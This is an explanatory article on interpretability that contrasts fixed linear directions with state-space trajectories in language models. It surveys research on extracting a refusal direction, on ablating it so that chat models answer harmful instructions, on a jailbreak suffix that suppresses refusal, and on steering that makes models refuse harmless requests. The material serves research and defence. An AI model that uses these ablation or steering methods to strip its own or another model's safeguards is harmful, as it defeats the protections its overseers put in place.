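# Describing language model behaviours: fixed linear directions or state-space trajectories

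## What a direction, a state and a trajectory are

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Interpretability researchers try to explain its behaviour from the numbers it computes to make a prediction. To explain a behaviour such as refusal, where the model declines a request, they often look for one direction in those numbers that is associated with the behaviour. Neuroscientists who record from many neurons at once have a similar problem, and they often describe how the activity of the whole population changes over time. Either kind of description can fit a language model, but the two rest on different assumptions and need different evidence.

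### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, thousands of them in a large model, and updates that list in a series of steps called layers. The list for one token at one layer is a hidden state, or activation. A hidden state with 4,000 numbers is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, which researchers call activation space.

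Each layer revises the list by adding to it. *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (2025), a study of how models spread the parts of a task over their layers, gives the update as

$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + A^{l} + F^{l}$$

where $h^{l}$ is the hidden state after layer $l$, and $A^{l}$ and $F^{l}$ are the outputs of the layer's two components, attention and a feed-forward network. The running sum is the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. The two components differ in their inputs, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) sets out: attention draws on the current token and all earlier ones, while the feed-forward network works on the current token alone. Within one pass through the network, then, information moves between tokens only through attention.

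After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one token, appends it to the text and runs again on the longer text.

### Directions and scores

A direction is a fixed vector in activation space that researchers take to stand for a concept or a behaviour. The score of a hidden state along a direction is its projection onto that direction: multiply the matching entries and add up the products. Real hidden states are too long to print, so take an invented model whose hidden states have three numbers, and the direction $d = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, which has length 1. Over four tokens, at one layer, the model might produce this:

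| Token | Hidden state | Score along $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| 2 | (3, −1, 2) | 1 |
| 3 | (2, 1, 0) | 2 |
| 4 | (5, 0, 2) | 3 |

The hidden state changes with no obvious pattern, while the score rises by one per token. For $d$ to represent refusal, the score should rise whenever refusal is more strongly present. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) describes this steady relation between score and property as the working assumption behind fixed directions.

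Steering means changing behaviour by adding a vector to hidden states while the model runs. Adding $2d$ at the third token changes (2, 1, 0) to (3.2, 2.6, 0) and raises the score from 2 to 4. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the rationale that if a single direction encodes a feature, adding or subtracting that direction controls the feature directly. Directional ablation removes the part of the hidden state that lies along the direction. At the third token, it changes (2, 1, 0) to (0.8, −0.6, 0), which reduces the score along $d$ to zero and leaves the part at right angles to $d$ unchanged.

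A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from hidden states. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the entries, so its weights form a direction too, but that direction may not be useful for steering. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) notes that in image and text encoders, a probe may separate two classes well even when no single consistent vector turns members of one into members of the other. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the vector representing a feature and the vector that best reads it out can be almost at right angles, although the two must line up closely if both have lengths near 1. A probe has to distinguish the feature from everything else in the data, and the best vector for doing so may differ from the one the model adds when the feature is present.

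All of these methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features of their input as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 447 new papers that used the phrase in 2025, against 11 in 2023. The survey lists several counterexamples to the strong form of the hypothesis, which covers all features. The weak form covers some features and is hard to refute. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of this kind is testable only if it specifies the model, the place in the network, the exact feature and the dataset. Their best example is a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes were 62 to 75 per cent accurate at telling black pieces from white ones, but reached 99 per cent at telling "my" pieces from "your" pieces. Someone who had run only the first test might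 have concluded that the model did not represent the board linearly.

### States, trajectories and rules

In the study of dynamical systems, a state is a description complete enough to determine what happens next, barring outside influences. *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with a pendulum. The pendulum's state consists of both its position and its velocity, because at the bottom of its swing it may be moving left or right. As it swings, a plot of velocity against position traces a curve, which is its trajectory. The equation of motion assigns an arrow to every point of the plot, including states the pendulum has never been in, showing where a pendulum in that state would go next. An outside influence, such as a push with a finger, is called an input.

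For time that moves in steps, the general form is

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ the input and $f$ the rule. A dynamical model is a rule of this kind. A trajectory on its own is just a record of the states visited.

Anyone who wants to apply this to a language model must first decide what counts as a time step. The usual choices are a layer, a token, a sentence and a conversation turn.

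Along the layer axis, a trajectory follows one token's hidden state through the stack during a single pass. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) took this view in *Transformer Dynamics*, explicitly inspired by neuroscience. They found that individual entries of the residual stream had strong continuity from layer to layer, and that the state followed a curved path when reduced to a few dimensions. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) describes a mathematical motive for the view, which is that an update that adds something to the current state resembles a step of Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation by computer. But each layer has its own weights, so the update rule changes at every step.

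A trajectory along the token axis keeps the layer fixed and steps from one token to the next. The network produces each new token with the same weights, from an input one token longer than the last. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026), which looks for signs of chaos in hidden states and generated text, calls paths over tokens horizontal and paths over layers vertical. Its update rule acts on the hidden states of the whole context window, but the path it analyses follows only the newest token.

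Unlike a pendulum's state, a language model's newest hidden state does not determine what comes next on its own, because attention also draws on all the earlier tokens. It also does not feed directly into the next token's hidden state at the same layer. The model computes the next token's hidden state at layer 15 from the output of layer 14, so changing the current token's hidden state at layer 15 affects the next token at layer 16 and above. It affects the next token at layer 15 only if it changes which token the model writes. A rule that predicts each hidden state from the previous one at the same layer may still work well, but it summarises the network's behaviour rather than reproducing its computation.

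Single tokens are often too small a unit for following the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. *The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025) defines a reasoning trajectory as the sequence of representations a model gives to a text as the text grows, and researchers can extend the text one sentence at a time. They then have to reduce the hidden states of many tokens to one, for example by averaging them or keeping the last, and the trajectory depends on the method they choose.

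On the turn axis, one step is a user's message together with the model's reply. The user writes something new at every step, so much of the movement comes from outside the model. In the notation above, $u$ may account for most of the movement, and an analysis that leaves it out will attribute to the network changes that the user caused.

A finding along one axis need not hold along another. For example, a score that rises from layer to layer at the last token of a prompt may stay flat across the tokens of the reply.

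### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who writes that a behaviour "evolves" inside a model could mean any of these:

1. The score moves along a fixed direction.
2. The behaviour needs several dimensions at a single moment.
3. The relevant direction changes with time or context.
4. The next state follows from the present one, and the input, by a stated rule.

Only the last is a dynamical model.

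The table shows the score along a fixed direction $d$ rising over four tokens. A graph of the score against token number could easily carry the caption "dynamics of refusal", even though every score is measured with the same vector, which was found once.

A representation can need several dimensions even if it doesn't change over time. Lee and colleagues cite work showing that language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. A circle takes two coordinates, because projecting it onto any single line puts days from opposite sides on or near each other. Neuroscientists call such multi-dimensional structure a subspace or a manifold, and Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026) ask people to distinguish the two in *The geometry of cognition*, a review of methods for studying neural populations. A subspace is the flat set of points that several directions span, and a projection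 method produces one directly. A manifold may be curved, and researchers have to infer it by showing that its shape is reproducible.

Now suppose the direction changes, so that from the fifth token onwards the invented model carries the same property along (0, 0, 1). A probe fitted to the first four tokens would then miss it, although the information would still be there. Bayones and colleagues describe a similar change in recordings from prefrontal cortex during a task that involves comparing two vibrations separated by a delay. The frequency of the first vibration can be decoded throughout the delay, while the population state that carries it keeps changing. Such a changing code can coexist with a stable subspace, so a behaviour may fail a test for one fixed direction but pass a test for a fixed set of directions. Even a complete list of the direction at each token would not give a researcher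 a way to predict the next one.

The rule "the next score is the present score plus one" is a dynamical model of the invented data. It is a poor model because it rests on only four points, but it predicts a score of 4 at the fifth token and can be tested against that token. The rule also describes movement along a fixed direction. The two kinds of description can therefore be compatible, with the direction defining the state and the rule describing how the state changes.

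The score might also rise simply because each hidden state reflects the words so far and the text is becoming more refusal-like. Motor neuroscientists worked on a version of this ambiguity for about thirty years.

### How neuroscience came to population dynamics

Georgopoulos, Kalaska and colleagues (1982), in *On the Relations Between the Direction of Two-Dimensional Arm Movements*, recorded single cells in the motor cortex of monkeys, the part of the brain most closely tied to voluntary movement. The animals moved a handle from the centre of a board to one of eight lights around it. Of 323 cells active in the task, 241 fired at rates that varied in an orderly way with the direction of the movement. For about three-quarters of those, a cosine described the firing rate $D$:

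$$D = b_0 + c_1 \cos(\theta - \theta_0)$$

Here $\theta$ is the direction of the movement, and $\theta_0$ is the cell's preferred direction, the one for which it fires most.

Because cells are this broadly tuned, no single cell can identify a movement. Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz (1988), in *Primate Motor Cortex and Free Arm Movements to Visual Targets*, combined the activity of 475 cells. They represented each cell as a vector in its preferred direction, weighted according to its firing. The sum of these vectors, the population vector, pointed on average within 14.6 degrees of the actual movement in three-dimensional space. They also computed the population vector every 20 milliseconds and joined the results tip to tail, which produced a "neural trajectory" that looked much like the path of the arm. The method repeats a readout over time and does not predict the next vector from the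 present one, so it closely resembles tracking a score along a direction in a language model.

However, many neurons did not keep their preferences. Wang, Chen and Cui (2022), in *From Parametric Representation to Dynamical System*, report that some cells had one tuning while the animal prepared a movement and the opposite tuning while it moved. Researchers could keep the tuning account by adding parameters and time-varying terms, but the descriptions became increasingly complicated and did not generalise.

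Krishna Shenoy, a neuroscientist at Stanford, and a group of colleagues including Mark Churchland proposed a different starting point. In 2012 Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues, in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, put the two views side by side as equations. On the tuning view, the firing rate of neuron $n$ depends on what the movement is doing:

$$r_n(t) = f_n(\text{param}_1(t), \text{param}_2(t), \ldots)$$

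On the dynamical view, the rate of change of the whole population's activity depends on that activity itself, plus an input:

$$\dot{r}(t) = f(r(t)) + u(t)$$

If the second equation is right, tuning to direction may still appear in the recordings, but as a by-product. Their data from four monkeys gave reasons to take the equation seriously. A single neuron's tuning during preparation had, on average, almost no correlation with its tuning during movement. The population's state just before the reach predicted its later states reasonably well, and those states rotated the same way whichever way the arm went. Churchland and Cunningham, in *A Dynamical Basis Set for Generating Reaches*, later stressed that different reaches may start from different states but must all follow the same rule $f$, which makes the proposal easier to disprove.

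Some critics held that the rotations were an artefact of the analysis. Wang and colleagues grant that the dynamical account explains population activity during reaching better than tuning does, but complain that it relies on qualitative description and pictures and is less closely tied to behaviour. The dynamical approach spread despite these criticisms. David Sussillo, a co-author of the review by Vyas and colleagues, had worked with Omri Barak on analysing trained artificial networks by approximating them with simple linear rules in different regions of their state space. *The whole prefrontal cortex is premotor cortex* (Fine and Hayden, 2021) proposed extending the approach from motor areas to the prefrontal cortex, which neuroscientists associate with planning and control.

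The question carries over easily to language models, whose hidden states are also joint activity patterns of many units. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) traces representation engineering, a family of methods for reading and steering hidden states, to the "Hopfieldian" view in neuroscience, which looks for explanations in the state space of a population rather than in circuits of particular neurons. Work on directions uses the idea of a state space but mostly leaves out the rule for how the state changes.

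### Known equations and unknown ones

Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that neuroscientists do not know the precise equations or parameters of the circuits they record. Neuroscientists therefore usually train a recurrent neural network, an artificial network that feeds its own state back into itself at each step, until it reproduces the recordings or performs the animal's task. They then study the network as a stand-in for the brain.

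Researchers who hold a language model's weights have no such gap to fill, because they know every equation exactly, can read every hidden state, and can rerun the same prompt with one number changed. Jaca and colleagues, for instance, calculated exact derivatives for the separate components of a model, which nobody can do for a cortex. They found that attention and the feed-forward network amplify small disturbances, while normalisation (which rescales hidden states) and the residual connections limit them.

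This changes the purpose of a fitted dynamical model. In neuroscience, $f$ would be a discovery about an unknown system. In a language model, the true $f$ is already specified by billions of parameters, and a fitted rule simplifies it. The fitted rule is useful if it is short enough to understand and predicts states, or the effects of interventions, that its makers did not use to fit it. A direction is an even more drastic simplification. Anyone who has the weights can run the original model to measure the error of either simplification.

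## Extracting a direction for refusal and testing it by intervention

To find a direction for refusal, researchers record a model's hidden states on two contrasting sets of prompts, average them within each set, and subtract one average from the other. They then add the resulting vector to the hidden states or remove it, and check whether the model's answers change.

### The general method

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, set out the approach for many concepts at once and modelled it on brain imaging. An experimenter chooses stimuli that differ in the concept, gives the model a task that should involve the concept, records the hidden states and fits a linear model to them. For truthfulness, the experimenter might give the model a statement, ask how truthful it is and record the hidden state at the last token before the answer. Between 5 and 128 stimuli were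 typically enough. They usually paired the hidden states, subtracted within each pair and ran principal component analysis on the differences to find the line along which these vary most. They took a hidden state's score along that line as the reading for the concept.

They also sorted the possible evidence by what it can show. If the score predicts the concept in new data, the two are correlated. If stimulating or suppressing the activity changes the behaviour, the activity has a causal effect. If removing the activity lowers performance, the activity is necessary. To show that it is sufficient, the experimenter has to remove the concept completely, put back only the identified activity and see the behaviour return. Most of their own experiments tested correlation and causal effect.

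### Extracting the refusal vector

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this approach to refusal, with a simpler way of getting the vector. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Chat models wrap every request in a fixed template, and the researchers recorded hidden states at the template tokens that follow the request. Those tokens are the same for every prompt, so any difference between their hidden states must come from the request, through attention. For each layer $l$ and each of these token positions $i$, they computed the two averages and subtracted:

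$$\mu_i^{l} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{l}(t), \qquad \nu_i^{l} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{l}(t), \qquad r_i^{l} = \mu_i^{l} - \nu_i^{l}$$

Here $x_i^l(t)$ is the hidden state for prompt $t$. The method's name is difference-in-means.

Suppose hidden states had only two entries, with a mean of (3, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then $r = (2, 0)$. Scaled to length 1, it becomes $\hat r = (1, 0)$. The second entry has the same average in both sets, so it drops out. The two interventions are

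$$\text{addition: } x' = x + r \qquad\qquad \text{removal: } x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} x$$

Addition moves a typical harmless state from (1, 1) to (3, 1), the harmful average. Directional ablation subtracts a state's whole score along $\hat r$, so a state at (2.5, 1) loses 2.5 times $\hat r$ and ends at (0, 1). Harmless prompts score 1 on average, so (0, 1) is not a typical harmless state. Ablation can therefore put the model in a state that no ordinary prompt produces.

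The subtraction also keeps everything else that differs on average between the two sets. Harmful and harmless requests differ in content as well as in whether the model refuses them, so the vector could reflect either. *ALTSTEER* (2026) therefore compares harmful prompts that a model refuses with harmful prompts that it answers, which reduces the contribution of harmful content. The choice matters because, as *Minionese* (2026) reports, Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. They also found that some models still represented a request as harmful when a jailbreak had caused them to answer it.

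The procedure yields one candidate vector for every combination of layer and token position. To choose one, Arditi and colleagues tested each candidate on 32 further harmful and 32 further harmless prompts. To save time, they measured the probability that the reply would open with a token typical of refusals, such as the "I" of "I cannot", instead of generating whole answers. They chose the candidate whose removal lowered that probability most on harmful prompts, provided that on harmless prompts adding it produced refusals and removing it barely changed the model's predictions. They excluded the last fifth of the layers because a vector there might only represent the word "I", and removing it would block that word without changing the decision to refuse.

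This means that the researchers picked the layer and token where intervention works best. The model need not settle the matter at that point.

### Results in thirteen chat models

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used none of the final test prompts to find or choose the direction. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. When the researchers removed the direction at every layer and token, refusal rates fell. A separate classifier judged many of the replies unsafe, so the models had done more than drop their stock apologies.

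The researchers then added the vector at a single layer, across all tokens, for 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse them. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B answered that it could not provide the information because yoga can be dangerous. This reason suggests that the vector represents some notion of harm, not only an instruction to decline. Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" to describe what the vector does, and say that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or something with no simple name.

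Removing the direction had little effect on general ability. In the largest model of each family, scores on three standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original model's. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five models. That test includes questions on misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

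The refusal direction also tracked refusal when only the prompt's text changed, without intervention on the hidden states, though the evidence comes from one string in one model. In the smallest Qwen model, adding a certain string of characters to the end of a harmful request stopped the model from refusing. The same string reduced the hidden state's similarity to the refusal direction to about the level of harmless prompts, while random strings of equal length left it high.

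Arditi and colleagues call their work an existence proof and say their method of extracting the vector is probably not the best. They also caution that the finding may not extend to larger, proprietary or later models. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, have since steered refusal with difference-in-means vectors in three newer small models, including Qwen 3 8B with its written reasoning switched off. Their results therefore do not cover models that reason in writing before answering.

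### What removal and addition show

Removing the direction shows that refusal depends on something along it. A push along the direction is also enough to trigger refusal when the rest of the hidden state is unchanged. Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient. Under the stricter standard of Zou and colleagues, showing sufficiency would require the recovery experiment, which restores only the direction.

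Both interventions can succeed even when refusal depends on more than one number. If the model in the two-dimensional example refuses whenever the two entries add up to more than 3, it refuses at the harmful average (3, 1) and complies at the harmless average (1, 1). Removal stops a refusal by moving (2.5, 1) to (0, 1), and addition causes one by moving (1, 1) to (3, 1). Yet the second entry counts as much as the first. The model would refuse a prompt at (1, 2.5), even though its score is no higher than that of an average harmless prompt. Difference-in-means missed the second entry because the two sets of prompts happened to have the same average in it. Something similar may happen in practice, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removal leaves other components of refusal in place.

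There is also a mathematical reason not to read too much into a successful addition. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from the fact that for a small push, the change in the model's output is roughly proportional to the push:

$$\Delta o \approx \alpha J v$$

Here $v$ is the steering vector, $\alpha$ its strength and $J$ the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the hidden state. If a vector $v_0$ has no effect on the output, so that $J v_0 = 0$, then $J(v + v_0) = J v$. The vectors $v$ and $v + v_0$ point in different directions but have the same effect, so no behavioural test can show which one the model uses. This argument holds when $\alpha$ is small. It is also weaker across many prompts, because $J$ changes with the prompt and a vector that has no effect on the output for one prompt may have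 an effect for another.

Their experiments covered five traits, such as formality and politeness, in two models, and did not include refusal. Adding random perpendicular vectors to a steering vector changed its effect by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. They also compared vectors from two extraction methods by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarities ran from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the effects differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. The −0.54 was for sentiment, and if two vectors that point in largely opposite directions leave the text about equally positive, perhaps neither had much effect.

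Cheng and colleagues provide firmer evidence, and theirs is about refusal. They compared the difference-in-means vector with two trained vectors, one trained on next-token prediction and the other on pairs of preferred and dispreferred answers. The three had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42. They then traced which connections between the model's components carried each vector's effect. In each of three models, roughly a tenth of the connections reproduced 85 per cent of the difference-in-means vector's effect. In the two models where they compared all three vectors, the connections they found for one vector also worked for the others. A random set of connections twice as large reproduced less than 10 per cent of the effect.

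Cheng and colleagues also examined how the vectors act through attention. Attention first determines which earlier tokens to draw on, then copies information from them. Freezing the choice of tokens reduced the effect of steering by only 8.83 per cent, so the vectors work mainly by changing what attention copies. Several quite different vectors thus activate much the same machinery in later layers, which makes it more likely that the model has a shared mechanism for refusal and less likely that any one of the vectors is the quantity that normally drives it.

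These interventions don't show when the direction matters. Removal acts on all layers and tokens, and addition acts on all tokens, so either could succeed whether the direction matters only briefly or throughout the reply.

### Averages that hide failures

For other behaviours, steering is often unreliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tests steering on 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, using questions with two possible answers. It measures how far steering shifts the model's preference towards the answer that displays the behaviour. The average shift was in the intended direction, but on about a third of the questions the preference moved the opposite way. That share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent, depending on the behaviour.

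Better training prompts did not solve this. The thesis compares seven ways of writing them, with and without explicit instructions and worked examples. The seven methods produced vectors for the same behaviour with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but they performed about equally well and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. This suggests that the problem comes more from how the model represents the behaviour than from how the prompts are worded.

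Turning up the strength has a cost. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts hardly responded at standard strengths. A much larger multiplier moved nearly all of them, but often made the text incoherent or took it off topic. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured the two effects separately. For a prompt $q$ with one answer $A_p$ that expresses the concept and one answer $A_n$ that expresses its opposite, the model's preference is

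$$\log \frac{P(A_p \mid q)}{P(A_n \mid q)}$$

Xu and colleagues used the total probability of the two answers to measure whether the model could still do the task. Preference grew in proportion to the strength of the intervention at first and then levelled off. The ability to do the task was highest near zero strength and declined with a push in either direction. They explain this by assuming that normal hidden states lie on or near a manifold and that later layers process states far from it poorly.

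Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and used another model to grade its free text. They found a less favourable curve, in which expression of the trait peaked early as steering strength increased, then fell. Coherence averaged 49 out of 100 under steering, against about 88 when they asked for the behaviour in the prompt. An experimenter who tries only one strength could therefore miss a usable direction or mistake damage to the model for successful steering.

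### What predicts success

Several studies looked for properties of the hidden states that reveal in advance whether a vector will work. The thesis on unreliability tests two. One is directional agreement: take the difference between the hidden states for each pair of contrasting examples, and calculate its average cosine similarity with the steering vector. The other is how well the two sets separate along the vector, which the discriminability index measures:

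$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_+^2 + s_-^2)}}$$

Here $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the average scores of the two sets, and $s_+$ and $s_-$ are their standard deviations. In the two-dimensional example, the averages are 3 and 1. If both standard deviations are 0.5, $d'$ is 4 and the sets hardly overlap. If both are 2, $d'$ is 1 and the sets overlap heavily. The steering vector is the same in both cases. Higher agreement and higher $d'$ were both associated with larger effects and fewer reversals.

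Part of the link between agreement and effect size may be mechanical. When the individual differences point in many directions, they partly cancel, so their average is short. The thesis adds that average without normalising its length, so behaviours with poor agreement also tend to get a weaker push. A weaker push alone would not explain why answers move the wrong way.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the work to six models and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

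$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

which is the squared length of the steering vector $\mu$ divided by the total spread of the two sets over all dimensions. The correlation survived when they controlled for dataset or for layer. To find out why the ratio works, they built artificial data in which they knew the true direction. The ratio closely tracked how near difference-in-means came to that direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91. So steering may fail because the subtraction recovers the wrong vector. But their artificial data always contained a true direction. They cannot rule out the explanation that the thesis prefers, which is that some behaviours have no single direction to recover.

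Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, used a different sort of predictor, the logit lens. This applies the model's final output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer and checks whether the correct next word comes out on top. Billa distinguishes three situations:

- The concept is not yet present at the layer, and no steering method can work.
- A non-linear probe can find the concept but the logit lens cannot, and difference-in-means fails.
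- The logit lens finds the concept, and difference-in-means works.

A layer that works for steering refusal may not work for another concept. In Gemma 2 2B, the non-linear probe could recover facts at layer 15 with more than 70 per cent accuracy while the logit lens scored zero, but steering had no effect there and worked only at later layers. For refusal in a small Llama model, the two sets of prompts were almost perfectly separable at the middle layer, and steering worked at that same layer.

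The studies do not all agree:

| Study | Predictor | Measure of success | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattarai and Alhanai | Signal-to-noise ratio | Change in preferred answer per unit of strength | 0.69 to 0.82 across six models |
| Bhattarai and Alhanai | Directional agreement | Change in preferred answer per unit of strength | 0.63 to 0.82 across six models |
| Billa | Best logit-lens accuracy at any layer | Rise in probability of the target word | 0.86 to 0.91 across five models (rank correlation) |
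| Bas and Novak | Separation between the two sets, ignoring spread | Trait expression in free text | −0.045 in one model |

Bas and Novak's null result has at least two possible explanations. They did not divide the separation by the spread of the examples, and the two-dimensional example shows how much that can matter. They also graded free text, while the other studies measured the probabilities of fixed answers or single words. A vector can shift those probabilities reliably and still produce poor prose. Billa's high figures also come from a narrow test, since the predictor and the outcome both concern whether the model outputs one particular word. Across five families of more varied tasks, the correlation dropped to 0.18 and was not significant.

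All the figures in the table compare whole behaviours or concepts. Predicting what a vector will do to a single input is harder, and Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, offer a reason. A space with $d$ dimensions has room for at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so a model that represents more concepts than that must let some of them overlap. For any one input there is an ideal path from its present hidden state to a state that expresses the concept. A steering vector that comes from averages will depart from that path:

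$$v = v_{\text{axis}} + v_{\perp} + \epsilon$$

The first term runs along the ideal path, the second is a sideways push and the third is a remainder with little effect. The sideways push helps if it contains more of the target concept than of competing ones; otherwise it delays or suppresses the target concept. Gao and colleagues argue that one can predict the size of the sideways push from the hidden states but not whether it will help, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same difference vector.

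*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.034, indistinguishable from zero, between the similarity of difference vectors and the outcome of steering on individual inputs. So although high agreement between difference vectors is a reason to expect that a vector will work on most prompts of a given kind, an experimenter still has to run the model to learn what it does to a particular prompt.

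## Checking whether one direction is enough at a single moment

When one direction fails to capture a behaviour, the behaviour may need several directions, or a curve, at a single layer and token. A rule for how the state changes over time would not help in that case, because the description covers only one moment. Before considering dynamics, an experimenter can compare the directions for different forms of the behaviour, test whether several directions each have their own effect, and look for a curve in the hidden states.

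### Eleven kinds of refusal

Language models refuse requests for help with a crime, but also questions that leave out essential information, questions that assume the model has a body, and requests to transcribe a recording they cannot hear. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues) collects 11 such categories of refusal from four public test sets. For each category, the paper extracts a difference-in-means vector from 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 harmless ones, using the hidden states at one layer and one token, just before the reply begins.

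In Gemma 2 9B, two vectors from different categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. The vectors for hate speech and for help with crimes were almost the same (0.92). The vector for incomplete requests was almost perpendicular to the one from XSTest, a test set for excessive refusal (−0.06). Sampling noise does not explain the differences, because vectors from separate samples of the same category had average similarities above 0.95. The categories formed two groups, one for safety and content policy and one for requests that the model cannot fulfil or understand.

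Low similarity does not prove that the model has a separate mechanism for each category, since a difference-in-means vector also picks up the topic of the prompts. In the same work, Joad and colleagues reduced this problem by computing a vector from harmless prompts alone, subtracting the mean for those the model had answered from the mean for those it had refused. This vector had a similarity of only about 0.10 to the usual one, which compares refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones. It was somewhat less stable from sample to sample, but not nearly enough to explain such a low similarity. Much of what researchers call the refusal direction therefore seems to depend on the prompts being harmful.

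### Why many directions can act as one control

Joad and colleagues then steered three models with each of the 11 vectors. In all three, refusals of harmless requests rose along with refusals of harmful ones, whichever vector they used. They describe this as a single control knob.

The vectors' effects look similar partly because the steering is so strong. At the highest strength, Gemma refused roughly 90 per cent or more of both harmful and harmless prompts with every vector, which would hide differences between the vectors. At a lower strength, it refused 91 to 99 per cent of harmful prompts, but between 38 and 82 per cent of harmless ones, depending on the vector. So the vectors differ in how strongly they affect refusal, even if they all push the model in the same direction.

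The vectors also differ in the kind of refusal they produce. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered with the vector for incomplete requests replied that it did not understand. When Gemma was steered with the vector for requests that treat the model as human, all 25 of its test replies to harmful prompts cited its own limitations. This effect was weaker in Llama 3 8B, which most often refused on safety grounds when steered with the same vector.

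The invented model with two-entry hidden states, which refuses whenever the entries add up to more than 3, shows how perpendicular directions can act as the same control. From (1, 1), a push of 2 along the second entry gives (1, 3) and causes refusal, just as the same push along the first entry does, because only the sum matters. More generally, suppose a later layer bases the decision on a weighted sum $w \cdot x$ of the hidden state. Adding a vector $r$ with strength $\alpha$ changes that sum by

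$$\alpha \, (w \cdot r)$$

so any vector with $w \cdot r > 0$ will cause refusal if the push is strong enough.

Removing the direction by setting the first entry to zero stops the refusal at (2.5, 1), but (0.5, 3.5) becomes (0, 3.5), where the model still refuses. So a direction can be enough to cause refusal on any prompt even if removing it stops only some refusals.

Joad and colleagues found this pattern when they removed a direction derived from safety prompts. Gemma had originally refused every harmful prompt in the test. After the removal, it still refused 34 to 45 per cent of prompts in the four non-safety categories, but at most 15 per cent in any other category. They report that the three models still refused roughly 30 to 50 per cent of non-safety prompts, though a few results for Llama and Qwen were lower. The figures for those two models are also harder to interpret, because the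 test used prompts that Gemma had refused, and Llama and Qwen might have answered some of them even without the removal. Llama also still refused 43 per cent of one set of safety prompts, so the results do not divide neatly between safety and non-safety prompts.

The choice of prompts for extracting the vector also made a very large difference. In Gemma, ten of the 11 single-category vectors stopped fewer than 5 per cent of refusals across a mixed test set. One of the ten, from the safety dataset WildGuardMix, stopped 1.8 per cent, but a different selection of prompts from the same dataset produced a vector that stopped 76 per cent. Vectors from prompts spread evenly over all 11 categories stopped 35 to 46 per cent on average, depending on which of the three models was tested. An experimenter whose removal fails should therefore try several sets of prompts before concluding that one direction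 is not enough.

To find out what the vectors have in common, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to express a hidden state as the sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. For Gemma, the dictionary held 16,384 vectors per layer. Each entry is called a feature and ideally has a meaning that a person can name. For each category, the researchers listed the 1,000 features whose activity increased most in frequency from answered harmless prompts to refused harmful ones. At layer 20, 893 features were on all 11 lists. Lists that long may include many features that barely distinguish the two sets of prompts, so the overlap probably exaggerates how much the categories share.

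In a stronger result, the average of only ten feature vectors per category raised both kinds of refusal, much as the original vectors had, while random features had far less effect. Other features were specific to one or a few categories, such as requests to transcribe audio or to write harassing messages. The feature names are only a rough guide, because GPT-4 wrote them from examples and gave the same feature different names when the examples came from different categories.

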